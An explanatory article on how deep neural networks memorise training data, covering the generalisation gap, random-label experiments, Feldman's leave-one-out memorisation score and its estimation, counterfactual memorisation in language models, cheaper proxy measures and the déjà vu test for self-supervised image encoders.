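# Memorisation of training data by deep neural networks: the gap between training and held-out performance, its causes and its measurement

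## Training performance, held-out performance and what the gap between them shows

In machine learning, memorisation means that a trained model carries information about a particular training example beyond what it would have learned from the rest of the data. Deep neural networks, the models behind current image classifiers, image generators and chatbots, routinely memorise some of their training data. The most familiar sign is that they perform better on training examples than on new examples from the same source. This gap is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to memorisation.

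### Networks, loss and held-out data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each possible label. A language model takes text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The parameters determine which function the network computes, and training sets them from examples.

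Training aims to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network currently is. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. It is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard training procedure. The training program draws a small random batch of examples, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss on that batch, moves all of them a little that way, and repeats. Reaching the lowest loss often takes many epochs, or passes through the whole training set, so the network may process the same photograph or sentence dozens of times.

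Training adjusts a network's parameters only to improve its performance on the training set, so developers hold back some examples from the same source and never use them to adjust the parameters. These held-out data include validation data, which developers use to check progress during training, and test data, which they use to judge the finished model. A network generalises to the extent that it does well on held-out data.

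### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is performance on the training set minus performance on held-out data. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 98% of the photographs it was trained on and 70% of held-out photographs. Its generalisation gap is 28 percentage points.

For losses, the subtraction is reversed because a lower loss is better. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, define the gap as the expected loss over all the data the source could produce minus the loss on the training set. Researchers can't compute the expected loss exactly, so they estimate it from a held-out sample. The less representative the sample, the less reliable the estimate. If the held-out photographs in the example came from a different camera than the training photographs, some of the 28-point gap would be due to the camera.

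When the sample is sound, the gap is directly connected with memorisation because it measures how much examples gain, on average, from having been in the training set. Take two sets of 10,000 photographs from the same source, A and B, and train one network on each in the same way. The network trained on A gets 98% of the photographs in A right, while the network trained on B should get about 70% of them right, because they are held-out data for it. This difference of 28 points equals the gap between training and held-out accuracy. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent result for language models, showing that a model's average advantage over a twin trained on the other half of the data equals the generalisation gap in expectation.

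The gap is an average over examples, so different patterns of memorisation can produce the same gap. The 28 points could arise because training on the photographs takes 28% of them from certain failure to certain success and leaves the other 72% unaffected, or because it raises every photograph's chance of a correct label from 70% to 98%. In the second case, no photograph depends entirely on its own presence in the training set. Usynin and colleagues object to using the gap to measure memorisation because an average cannot identify the memorised examples. Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, likewise found the difference between training and validation loss too crude for the family of image generators they studied, and used statistics computed for each image instead. The corresponding method for a classifier scores a single example by training with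 and without it.

### What networks can do with random labels

A network can reach high training accuracy by memorisation alone. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed this with ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, kept those labels the same from epoch to epoch, and trained Inception V3, a standard classifier of the time, without retuning its settings. The network reached 95.20% accuracy on the training set but only 0.11% on held-out photographs, about what random guessing would give. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that random training labels have no statistical relationship to the test labels, so the model can't learn anything from them that would improve its held-out accuracy.

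The same experiments included runs with true labels, and runs with and without regularisers, which are meant to discourage a network from fitting the training data too closely. The regularisers were data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and weight decay (penalising large parameters). The gaps below are calculated from the reported accuracies.

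| Labels | Regularisers | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% | 14.34 |
| True | None | 99.53% | 59.80% | 39.73 |
| Random | Dropout, weight decay | 91.18% | 0.09% | 91.09 |
| Random | None | 95.20% | 0.11% | 95.09 |

The regularised networks trained on true labels and on random labels differ by only one percentage point in training accuracy, but the first classifies most new photographs correctly while the second is useless on them. Training accuracy alone is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything general. Regularisers also did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels, although one smaller network, AlexNet, failed to fit them on another dataset with weight decay.

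The experiment shows that networks can memorise random labels, but not whether they treat true labels the same way. Some of Zhang and colleagues' other runs suggest a mixture of memorisation and generalisation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they randomised only a fraction of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every fraction, and the held-out error rose steadily towards the 90% of pure guessing. At intermediate fractions, a single network fitted arbitrary labels and still classified new images better than chance. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise concludes from later research that pockets of memorisation can coexist with broad generalisation. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, describe the extreme case, usually called benign overfitting,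 in which a model fits even the noise in its training data almost perfectly and still generalises well.

A recent version of the random-label test adds a comparison between networks. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels, each from different random starting parameters. All 20 ended up in almost perfect agreement on the training images. On unseen images they grew more confident as training went on and also disagreed more with one another, with accuracy near chance. With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both sets. So the arbitrary labels did not lead the networks to any common rule for new images, and what each predicted there depended on where its parameters happened to start. (Why a network can fit such labels at all is a question about how training stores individual examples.)

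### Memorisation without overfitting

Classical overfitting is the stage of training when held-out performance gets worse while training performance continues to improve. Carlini and colleagues give a typical example, in which a large language model is trained on a small dataset. Its training loss falls throughout, while its validation loss falls until epoch 16 and then rises. Several earlier works equated memorisation with overfitting. Usynin and colleagues reject that view, and simple arithmetic shows why one can occur without the other.

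The classifier with 98% accuracy on its training set and 70% on held-out data might have reached those figures after 20 epochs, up from 80% and 65% after five. In that case, its held-out accuracy rose by five points, so there was no classical overfitting, but the gap grew from 15 points to 28. On average, including an example in the training set therefore raised accuracy on that example by more at epoch 20 than at epoch five.

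Carlini and colleagues found that a language model can memorise training data while its performance on new text is still improving. They planted one sentence in a body of financial news, "the random number is" followed by nine random digits, and tracked how the model ranked those digits against every other nine-digit string. The model could only have learned the digits from that sentence, so any preference for them was evidence of memorisation. After one epoch, the model rated the planted string about eight times likelier than a random alternative. In a run on a smaller sample of the news text, this preference grew until epoch 10, when the test loss also reached its lowest point. In a related test, they planted a social security number and stopped training at the lowest validation loss. Given the first few digits, the model completed the rest.

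Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that when memorisation occurs depends on the data. They fine-tuned language models, training existing models further on narrower datasets. With student essays containing names, email addresses and phone numbers, memorisation of these details rose throughout training. With invented job applications, where the model had to produce only the private details, memorisation stayed flat until the validation loss reached its minimum, then rose. They attribute the difference to validation loss being an average. In the essays, ordinary prose dominates that average, which keeps improving while the model memorises the phone numbers. Stopping at the lowest validation loss prevented much of the memorisation but not all of it, so a validation loss that is still falling is poor evidence that a model has not stored a given record.

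In Carlini and colleagues' run, memorisation stopped growing once the test loss had reached its minimum, whereas Ustaomeroglu and colleagues saw it grow until about ten times the best epoch. The choice of measure may explain part of this difference. In Carlini and colleagues' run, the planted digits already ranked first among a billion candidates by epoch 10, so their rank could not improve further.

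Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, reported that larger language models memorise more of their training data before validation performance begins to worsen. They counted a token as memorised whenever the model's top prediction for it was correct. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, point out that this is the same as accuracy on the training set. The result is weaker evidence of memorisation than it sounds, because a good model that had never seen the text would get many of the same tokens right.

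### Memorisation and correlation

That objection applies to any test that measures only what a model gets right. Carlini and colleagues note that a decent English language model should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. The nursery rhyme fits the patterns of the language better.

Images raise the same problem. If part of a photograph shows a basketball player, a model can infer that the cropped-out object is probably a basketball. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) calls this correlation, since players and balls appear together in many pictures. The paper contrasts it with a training photograph of a black swan. The researchers could recover the black swan from the model's internal representation of a crop that contained only water. When they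 did the same with a photograph the model had not seen, they could recover only that the missing object was some kind of waterbird.

A striking reconstruction of a training image does not by itself show that the model memorised it. If black swans were the only water animals in the data source, any model trained on it would connect water with black swans, and the inference would be correlation. Meehan and colleagues therefore class an association as correlation if other models, trained on similar data without the image, would probably make it too, and as memorisation if they would not. The same reasoning applies to text. According to *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), a model is generalising if it does well on a passage whether or not the passage was in its training set.

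### Fitting, retaining and outputting

In their survey, Wei and colleagues found no widely adopted definition of memorisation, and some definitions contradict one another. Much of the confusion comes from using one word for fitting a label, for retaining details of an example, and for being able to output it.

A label chosen at random from 1,000 classes carries about ten bits of information, so a network can fit random ImageNet labels without storing anything close to a copy of each photograph. With true labels, the network may not need to store any information about a particular photograph if a general pattern already predicts its label.

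A model can also retain far more of its training data than its label accuracy indicates. Meehan and colleagues studied image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The usual check for overfitting is to train a simple classifier on those numbers and compare its accuracy on training and held-out images. That gap changed by only a few points between 250 and 1,000 epochs of training. The researchers also devised their own score, which measures how much better a model infers the hidden object in its training images than a model that was not trained on them. Over the same period, this score rose from under 10% to over 30%.

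*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a training example. A successful extraction is evidence of memorisation because a model cannot reproduce stored text unless it holds that text. But a model may hold text that no known prompt brings out, so, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) stresses, a failed extraction does not show that the text was not memorised.

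López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) give direct evidence of this from image generators in *From Modes to Memories*. They added unusual pictures to a training set of 10,000 images, some once and others up to 32 times, and then drew 100,000 samples from the trained model. Pictures with fewer than about eight copies never appeared in the samples. They also ran each picture repeatedly through the generator's noise-removal step to test whether it stayed recognisably the same. This test showed that the generator had retained many of the added pictures that never appeared in the samples. Among these, it flagged 88.2% of the most unusual kind (coloured handwritten digits) and 22.0% to 48.6% of the others, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

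The main measures of memorisation capture different things. The memorisation score measures fitting by comparing how often models label an example correctly with and without it in the training set. The déjà vu test that Meehan and colleagues built for image encoders measures retained detail, as do measurements of stored information in bits. Extraction measures what training data a model outputs. Membership inference tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training set, and it can succeed on any trace the example left, even one too faint to reveal what the example contained.

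## Scoring one example by training with and without it

The generalisation gap measures how much examples gain on average from being in the training set, but it does not show which examples gain. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a score for each one. Take a training algorithm A, a training set S of n labelled examples, and one of those examples, number i, with input x_i and label y_i. Its memorisation score is

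$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here h is a trained model, and S^\i is the training set without example i. The first term is the probability that a model trained on the whole set gives example i its label. The second is the same probability for a model trained without it. These are probabilities because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data start from different parameters and go through the examples in a different order, so they can produce models that label the same example differently.

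Suppose the example is an odd photograph of a bobsled. Of 100 networks trained on the full set, 96 label it correctly. Of 100 networks trained without it, 21 do. The score is 0.96 − 0.21 = 0.75. For an ordinary bobsled photograph, the counts might be 99 and 98, which gives a score of 0.01. A photograph that no network ever labels correctly scores zero, so a low score can mean either that networks can learn the label from the other examples or that they fail to learn it even when trained on the photograph. The score can also be negative, though Feldman expects this to be rare with practical algorithms.

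An answer counts as correct if it matches the label in the training set, even if that label is wrong. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "dog", nearly all networks trained without it will answer "cat", and the second term will be close to zero. If networks trained with the photograph fit the wrong label, its score will be close to one. The probability of fitting an example equals its score plus the probability of getting it right without training on it. So whenever a network reliably fits a label that the other examples don't predict, the score must be high.

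### Why the scores average to the gap

Feldman's score measures for one example the same quantity that the generalisation gap measures for a whole training set. The score's first term, averaged over all the training examples, is the model's training accuracy, the share of those examples that it gets right.

The second term takes one more step. If the examples are independent draws from one source, then example i is simply another draw from that source for a model trained on the remaining n − 1. It is held-out data for that model. Averaged over examples and over possible training sets, the second term is therefore the expected held-out accuracy of a model trained on n − 1 examples. Subtracting gives

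$$\text{mean score}=\mathbb{E}[\text{training accuracy with } n]-\mathbb{E}[\text{held-out accuracy with } n-1]$$

The generalisation gap uses the held-out accuracy of a model trained on all n examples, so the two quantities differ slightly. Feldman says the difference is typically less than 1/n, or 0.002 percentage points for 50,000 examples.

A classifier with a gap of 28 points thus has a mean score of about 0.28, whether 28% of the photographs score 1 and the rest 0, or every photograph scores 0.28. For the Inception V3 network that fitted random ImageNet labels, the gap implies a mean score of about 0.95, which means the network had memorised almost every label it fitted.

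### Estimating all the scores at once

Computing the scores directly from the definition requires far too much computation. Estimating a probability to within a standard deviation of about 0.1 takes on the order of 100 training runs, and halving the error takes four times as many. The same runs on the full training set can be used for every example, but each example also needs a separate set of runs that leave it out. That makes about five million runs for 50,000 examples, and about 128 million for the 1.28 million training photographs in ImageNet.

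Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced this to a few thousand by leaving out many examples at a time. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each containing m of the n examples. Feldman and Zhang set m to 70% of n. They used 2,000 subsets for ImageNet, and 4,000 each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (50,000 small training images in 100 classes).
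2. Train one network from scratch on each subset.
3. For each training example, divide the networks into those whose subset contained it and those whose subset did not.
4. Calculate the share of each group that labels the example correctly, and subtract the second share from the first.

With 2,000 networks, about 1,400 train on the bobsled photograph and 600 do not. If 1,344 of the first group and 126 of the second label it correctly, the estimate is 0.96 − 0.21 = 0.75, as before. This method saves computation by reusing the same networks for every example. Each network serves as one trained with the example for the 70% of the training set it saw, and as one trained without it for the other 30%.

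This estimates a slightly different quantity from Feldman's original score, because the networks without a given example also lack 30% of the others. Suppose the training set contains two nearly identical photographs of a bobsled, and a network can label either one if and only if it trained on at least one of them. The original score of both is zero, because removing one photograph leaves the other. Under subsampling, a network that lacks the first photograph also lacks the second about 30% of the time, so both score about 0.3. Larger subsets would shrink this difference but leave fewer networks without each example. If each network trained on 95% of the data, only 100 of the 2,000 would lack a given photograph.

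The smaller training sets also raise the average score a little. On CIFAR-100, networks trained on 70% of the images reached 72.3% test accuracy, against about 76% for networks trained on all of them, so subsampling raises the average score by about 0.04 if both fit their training images equally well. The approximation seems good for individual images. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) computed the original leave-one-out scores for 150 random CIFAR-100 images and found that the subsampled estimates tracked them closely.

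Feldman and Zhang also proved a bound on the random error. If p is the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n, the expected squared error of each estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt}+\frac{1}{(1-p)t}+\frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

At a subset size of 70%, p is 0.3. The first two terms cover the noise from the smaller and larger groups of networks, respectively, and the third covers the risk that one group ends up far too small by chance. For t = 2,000, the terms are 1/600, 1/1,400 and a number below 10⁻¹⁶. They add up to about 0.0024, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.049. For t = 4,000, it is at most about 0.035.

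The bound is cautious because it must hold for every possible example. For the bobsled photograph, the success rates of 96% and 21%, measured with 2,000 networks, give an estimate of 0.75. The usual formula for proportions puts its standard deviation at about 0.017, so the estimate is clearly different from 0.6 but not from 0.74.

### The scores of 2020

Feldman and Zhang applied the method to ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. About 32% of the ImageNet training photographs scored 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 images (36%) scored 0.25 or more, their threshold for significant memorisation. MNIST had far less memorisation, which they attributed to its low variety and many examples of each digit. So these networks fitted about two thirds of the photographs without depending much on any single one, and the remaining third accounted for most of the gap between training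 and held-out performance.

When the researchers looked at the images, those with scores near zero were mostly typical of their class. Those with scores near one were unusual, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. (Feldman and Zhang then retrained without the high-scoring images, to test whether memorising them helps on new ones.)

Feldman and Zhang tested on CIFAR-100 whether the scores depend on the particular set of runs or on the network design, training 2,000 networks for each set of estimates. Two independent sets of ResNet50 runs yielded nearly the same images at most thresholds. The ResNet50 results also agreed strongly with those from ResNet18, Inception and DenseNet100. Designs whose results disagreed more also tended to differ more in accuracy, which is to be expected because a more accurate network gets more images right without training on them.

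Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut, and its failure revealed something about where networks memorise. A ResNet50 passes an image through many layers to produce a list of numbers, called the representation, which the last layer turns into class predictions. Feldman and Zhang trained one ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100 and saved the representation of every image. They then drew 4,000 subsets as before, but trained only a new last layer on each, which cut training time by a factor of 720. The last layer has more than 200,000 parameters, so it could in principle have memorised many labels.

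When only the last layer was retrained, 38 images scored 0.25 or more, compared with 18,099 when whole networks were trained. The new last layers gave the right label to almost every image, whether or not they had trained on it. The earlier layers had trained on all the images and had already moved the representations of unusual images close to those of others in their class, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training didn't make it held-out data. The new last layers scored 75.8% on the test set, about the same as the original network, whereas full networks trained on 70% of the images scored 72.3%. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens before the last layer. To measure memorisation of an example, every layer of the comparison networks therefore has to be trained without it.

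*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that the score effectively measures generalisation, because it shows whether a network can classify an image without having seen it. On CIFAR-100, the paper found no correlation between the scores and another measure of memorisation, how accurately a network predicts random labels for its training images.

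When a network fits nearly all its training images, the first term is close to one for all of them, so the score ranks examples mostly by the second term. Feldman and Zhang note that the second term typically equals one minus the score. But if an image has a first term of 0.96 and a second term of 0.21, training on it still supplied a label that the other images did not. The score can't detect anything else the network retained. A network may store the background of an ordinary photograph in detail, and the photograph will still score zero if the network can learn its label from other photographs.

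### Scoring documents

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) replaces correct labelling with next-token accuracy, because a language model has no single label to get right. This accuracy is the share of tokens in a document that the model's top prediction gets right when it is given the true preceding text. A document's counterfactual memorisation is the average accuracy on it of models trained with it, minus that of models trained without it.

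Tirumala and colleagues also count correctly predicted tokens, but they don't subtract the score of a model trained without the example. That subtraction removes the effect of common knowledge and stock phrases. A model trained on many documents about France will complete "Paris is a city in" correctly even if one of those documents is left out.

The researchers took the first 2²¹ documents (about 2.1 million) from each of three collections, RealNews (news articles), C4 (a broad sample of web pages) and Wiki40B:en (English Wikipedia). For each collection, they trained 400 language models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random 25% of the documents. About 100 models were therefore trained on any given document, and about 300 were not. The accuracies below are averages over the models, and the gaps are calculated from those averages.

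| Collection | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealNews | 47.59% | 31.09% | 16.50 |
| C4 | 44.21% | 27.90% | 16.31 |
| Wiki40B:en | 66.35% | 49.55% | 16.80 |

By the same reasoning as for images, the scores in each collection should average about 0.16 or 0.17. On RealNews, 85% of documents never scored above 0.2 during training, and only 0.5% stayed below 0.1 throughout, so most peaked between 0.1 and 0.2. The average there therefore reflects a small gain from almost every document, whereas the image classifiers gained a lot from about a third of their images and less from the rest.

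Part of this memorisation is due to unusually long training. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 epochs because their training sets were small, although validation accuracy began to fall at around epoch five. They note that developers usually train on massive datasets for fewer epochs. Memorisation kept growing as training continued. For about 59% of RealNews documents, the memorisation score rose at each point the researchers checked, and they found no document whose score fell by more than noise or early instability could explain.

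The highest scores went to text that looked unlike the rest of its collection. In RealNews, an old press notice entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, a page mixing Arabic and English scored 0.58, and a recipe with its list of ingredients scored 0.58. Reports of particular events scored lower, such as a story about a Texas student's suspension, at 0.28. Two almost identical stock-options notices, generated from one template for different companies, scored 0.036 each. Low-scoring Wikipedia articles included formulaic ones on small communities in Virginia.

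Scores were highest for documents of intermediate difficulty. The hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, had low scores because even models trained on them did not learn to predict them.

Repeated text scores low for a different reason. Removing one copy of a press release does little if others remain. When each model trains on a 25% subset of the data, a model that lacks a document with ten near-duplicates has a 94% chance of having trained on at least one of them. Among the roughly 38,000 RealNews documents with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model won't reproduce a document. The model may be able to recite the press release word for word even though each copy scores low. Zhang and colleagues point out that measures based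 on what a model generates instead rise with the number of copies.

Comparing one model trained with a document to one trained without it gives too noisy an estimate, because two runs differ for many other reasons. To see how many models are needed, Zhang and colleagues split the 400 models from their text experiments into separate groups and compared the document rankings from each group. The rankings agreed almost completely with 96 models per group, and agreement had levelled off by 192. Even 96 runs are impractical for a model that costs millions of dollars to train.

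### Cheaper substitutes for images

Researchers have looked for quantities that track the memorisation score without requiring thousands of training runs. Another approach applies the same definition to fewer examples. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), which compares image classifiers across scientific domains, removes only the hardest 5% of each training set and assumes that the other 95% are either not memorised or memorised about equally in every domain. This assumption needs checking, because over 30% of ordinary photographs had substantial memorisation scores in the 2020 results.

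Most substitutes instead use measurements from a single training run. They rely on networks' tendency to learn typical examples early, because many other examples share the same pattern, and unusual ones late. The simplest adds up an image's loss over the whole of training. The loss on an ordinary photo of a peacock falls quickly and stays low, whereas the loss on a photo of a peacock in an odd pose stays high for many epochs. *Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) calls the total cumulative sample loss. It takes about four orders of magnitude less computation than the full score, and almost no extra computation if a developer is training the network anyway.

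A related measure uses the gradient of the loss with respect to an image, which shows how much the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (2026), Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues square the size of this gradient and add it up over training to get the cumulative sample gradient. They also found that they could stop training when the overall size of the network's parameters peaks. With this early stopping, the measure takes up to five orders of magnitude less computation than the full score, and up to ten times less than cumulative loss.

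Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss bends around an image. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, compute it by nudging every pixel up or down at random by a small amount and squaring the size of the resulting change in the gradient. They average this over several nudges and all epochs. The loss should change smoothly with the pixels if many similar images support the label, but it can change abruptly around an image that the network had to fit individually.

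The table shows how well these measures match Feldman and Zhang's published scores over all training images. It also includes two older measures: the number of times a network forgets an image after learning it, and the image's loss at the end of training. Most of the figures come from *Towards Memorization Estimation*, but those for cumulative gradients come from a summary of *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* on the website Paper Notes.

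| Measure | CIFAR-100, cosine | CIFAR-100, Pearson | ImageNet, cosine | ImageNet, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative loss | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Cumulative gradients | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Loss curvature | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Times forgotten | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Final loss | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Both statistics equal 1 for a perfect match, but the Pearson correlation is more demanding because it compares how each list varies around its own average. Cosine similarity is high whenever two lists of positive numbers are roughly proportional, and can be high even if one list is nearly constant. The two statistics differ much more among the most memorised images. For the 5,000 most memorised CIFAR-100 images, loss curvature has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the scores but a Pearson correlation of only 0.16. These images all have high scores,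 so almost any list of similar positive numbers would have a high cosine similarity with them. Even cumulative loss has a Pearson correlation of 0.40 on this group, and 0.21 on the 50,000 most memorised ImageNet photographs. The substitutes can separate ordinary images from memorised ones fairly well, but they rank the memorised ones poorly.

The match also depends on the network and its settings. Garg and colleagues had reported higher cosine similarities for curvature, 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, using a ResNet18 with weight decay. Without weight decay, these fell to 0.73 and 0.66. When they investigated the drop, they found pairs of duplicate images with conflicting labels, such as a picture labelled both "girl" and "baby". Images from these pairs made up 36 of the 60 highest-curvature images in CIFAR-100 and 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet, but they did not stand out in the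 full scores.

Garg and colleagues suggest that Feldman and Zhang's networks did not train long enough to memorise these pairs fully, and that leaving out many images at once makes the scores of duplicates unreliable. Another, simpler reason is probably that a network must give identical images the same answer, so it can match only one of the two labels at a time. Their scores therefore can't both be close to one, however sharply the loss curves around the images. So some of the disagreement between a substitute and the full score reflects a real difference in what they measure.

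Examples that a network never learns have the highest cumulative loss but a memorisation score of zero, because training on them makes no difference. This difference between the two measures hardly matters for image classifiers that fit almost all their training examples. It would matter for language models like those of Zhang and colleagues, which still got more than half of their training tokens wrong on two of the three collections.

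Loss curvature has also been used to study image generators. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) first adapts Feldman's comparison to diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise step by step. It compares how likely the model is to produce a particular training picture, rather than label it correctly, with and without that picture in the training set. Measuring how often a generator reproduces its training data normally requires drawing many samples. In the paper's experiments, the curvature around training pictures tracked the largest frequency of memorised samples, and computing it required no samples.

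### Cheaper substitutes for text

Retraining a language model takes so much compute that some substitutes work with a finished model. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* splits a training passage into a beginning and an ending. It measures the probability of the ending after its true beginning, and divides this by the average probability of the same ending after thousands of other beginnings drawn at random from the training data. This average takes the place of the probability from a model that never saw the passage. A model may well continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", but the ratio is modest because "John Doe" is a common placeholder that is fairly likely after many other beginnings too. A rare name that is likely only after its true beginning gives a high ratio.

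The paper checked the metric against counterfactual memorisation on 50 passages from Wikipedia articles, retraining a model of 124 million parameters without each passage in turn. The two measures had a Pearson correlation of 0.71, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.65. These results are encouraging, but such a small test gives limited evidence about much larger models. The paper describes the metric as a way to rank passages, not as a calibrated replacement for the full score. One reason is that repeated exposure to an ending can make the model more likely to produce it after any beginning, which lowers the ratio when the model has strongly memorised the text.

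The metric nevertheless makes a large practical difference. In the largest Llama and OPT models, between 55% and 90% of the passages that earlier tests would have counted as memorised failed it, because their endings were common. About 40% of passages chosen because they occur only once in the training data also failed, so a passage that occurs once can still have an ending that is easy to guess. These percentages depend on the cut-off, which the paper sets separately for each model using endings known to be easy to predict.

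In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) use difference-in-differences, a method from economics. It requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, and a record of when the model trained on each batch of text. They measure how much the model's log-likelihood for a batch (the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the text) changes between the last checkpoint before the model trained on that batch and a later one. Then they subtract the change on validation text over the same period.

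Suppose the average log-likelihood of the sequences in a batch rises from −5,000 to −4,880, while that of validation sequences rises from −5,100 to −5,000. The batch gained 120 and the validation text gained 100 from the model's general improvement, so the estimate of memorisation is 20. The batch was easier to begin with, but this doesn't affect the estimate because it uses only the changes. The method assumes that the two would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither. Simply comparing training and validation performance requires the stronger assumption that the two sets of text are equally hard.

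The result also measures something different from the memorisation score. Feldman's definition averages over many possible training runs, so the score describes a training procedure applied to a dataset. Lesci and colleagues object that such a score gives little information about any specific model, which is what a copyright or privacy dispute would concern. Their own estimates are for one specific model, but each is an average over text that the model processed at about the same time. The average could be near zero even if the model had strongly memorised a few documents, so the method can't replace the full score for ranking documents. The main results also include no comparison with scores from retrained models.

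Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of eight language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers published the checkpoints and the order of the training data. They evaluated 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 validation sequences at 96 points in the first epoch. The models showed some memorisation of every batch immediately after training on it, but by the end of the epoch much of this had become indistinguishable from zero. The remaining memorisation was strongest for the text that the models had processed last. Larger models memorised more and kept it longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. The pattern over time was similar enough across sizes that results for the 410-million-parameter model predicted those for the 12-billion-parameter model.

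## Comparing two image models trained on disjoint data

The memorisation score requires an output that can be right or wrong, such as a label or the next token. An image encoder outputs only a representation, and many encoders train on unlabelled images. Meehan and colleagues devised the déjà vu test for these models. It measures whether a model can infer one part of a training image from another part better than a reference model that did not train on the image.

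### How an encoder learns without labels

In self-supervised learning, the training signal comes from the pictures themselves. The methods that Meehan and colleagues studied make altered views of each photograph by cropping it at random, flipping it and changing its colours, then adjust the encoder to give views of the same photograph similar representations. SimCLR, a well-known example, also moves the representations of different photographs apart. Otherwise the encoder could match views perfectly by giving every picture the same representation.

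Because many views are crops, the encoder learns to associate things that appear together. For example, one crop may show a duck and another only the pond around it. If many training photographs show ducks on ponds, associating ducks with ponds also helps with new pictures. But if only one training photograph shows a black swan, the encoder can lower its loss on that photograph in the same way, by associating one particular patch of water with a black swan, even if the association holds for no other picture.

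These encoders usually have two parts. The backbone, a large network, produces the representation that other programs normally use. The projector, a few more layers on top of the backbone, produces the output used to calculate the training loss. Developers usually discard the projector after training. Most of Meehan and colleagues' results concern the projector's output, where they expected memorisation to be strongest.

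### The steps of the test

The test uses ImageNet because its photographs are labelled and 456,567 of the training photographs also have boxes marking where the labelled object is. The self-supervised encoders are trained without the labels.

1. Split the training photographs into three sets with none in common: a target set A, a reference set B and a public set X of 500,000 photographs.
2. Train one encoder on A and another on B in the same way. These are the target model and the reference model.
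3. Take a photograph from A and cut out the largest background crop that does not overlap any object's box.
4. Feed the crop to the target model, and find the 100 photographs in X whose representations are closest to the crop's.
5. Take the most common label among those 100 photographs as the target model's guess about the hidden object.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the reference model, using its own representations of the crop and of X.

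The test needs the public set because an encoder can't name or draw an object. If the encoder places a crop of plain water among public photographs of black swans, their labels reveal the association. Meehan and colleagues also ran the test on photographs from B, with the models' roles reversed, and averaged the results. For their larger training sets, they added photographs without boxes and trained both encoders on some of them. This overlap does not affect the comparison, because they tested only photographs that just one of the encoders had been trained on.

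The reference model's accuracy measures correlation. It trained on the same kind of photographs as the target model but not on the one under test, so if it guesses the hidden object, it must have learned the association from other pictures. For the black swan, Meehan and colleagues write the relevant probability as

$$p_{\text{corr}}=\Pr\big(\text{object}=\text{black swan}\mid\text{crop}=\text{water}\big)$$

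where the probability is over all the photographs that the data source could produce. In practice, the reference models guessed the object far more often than the 0.1% that random guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve, so backgrounds do reveal a good deal about objects.

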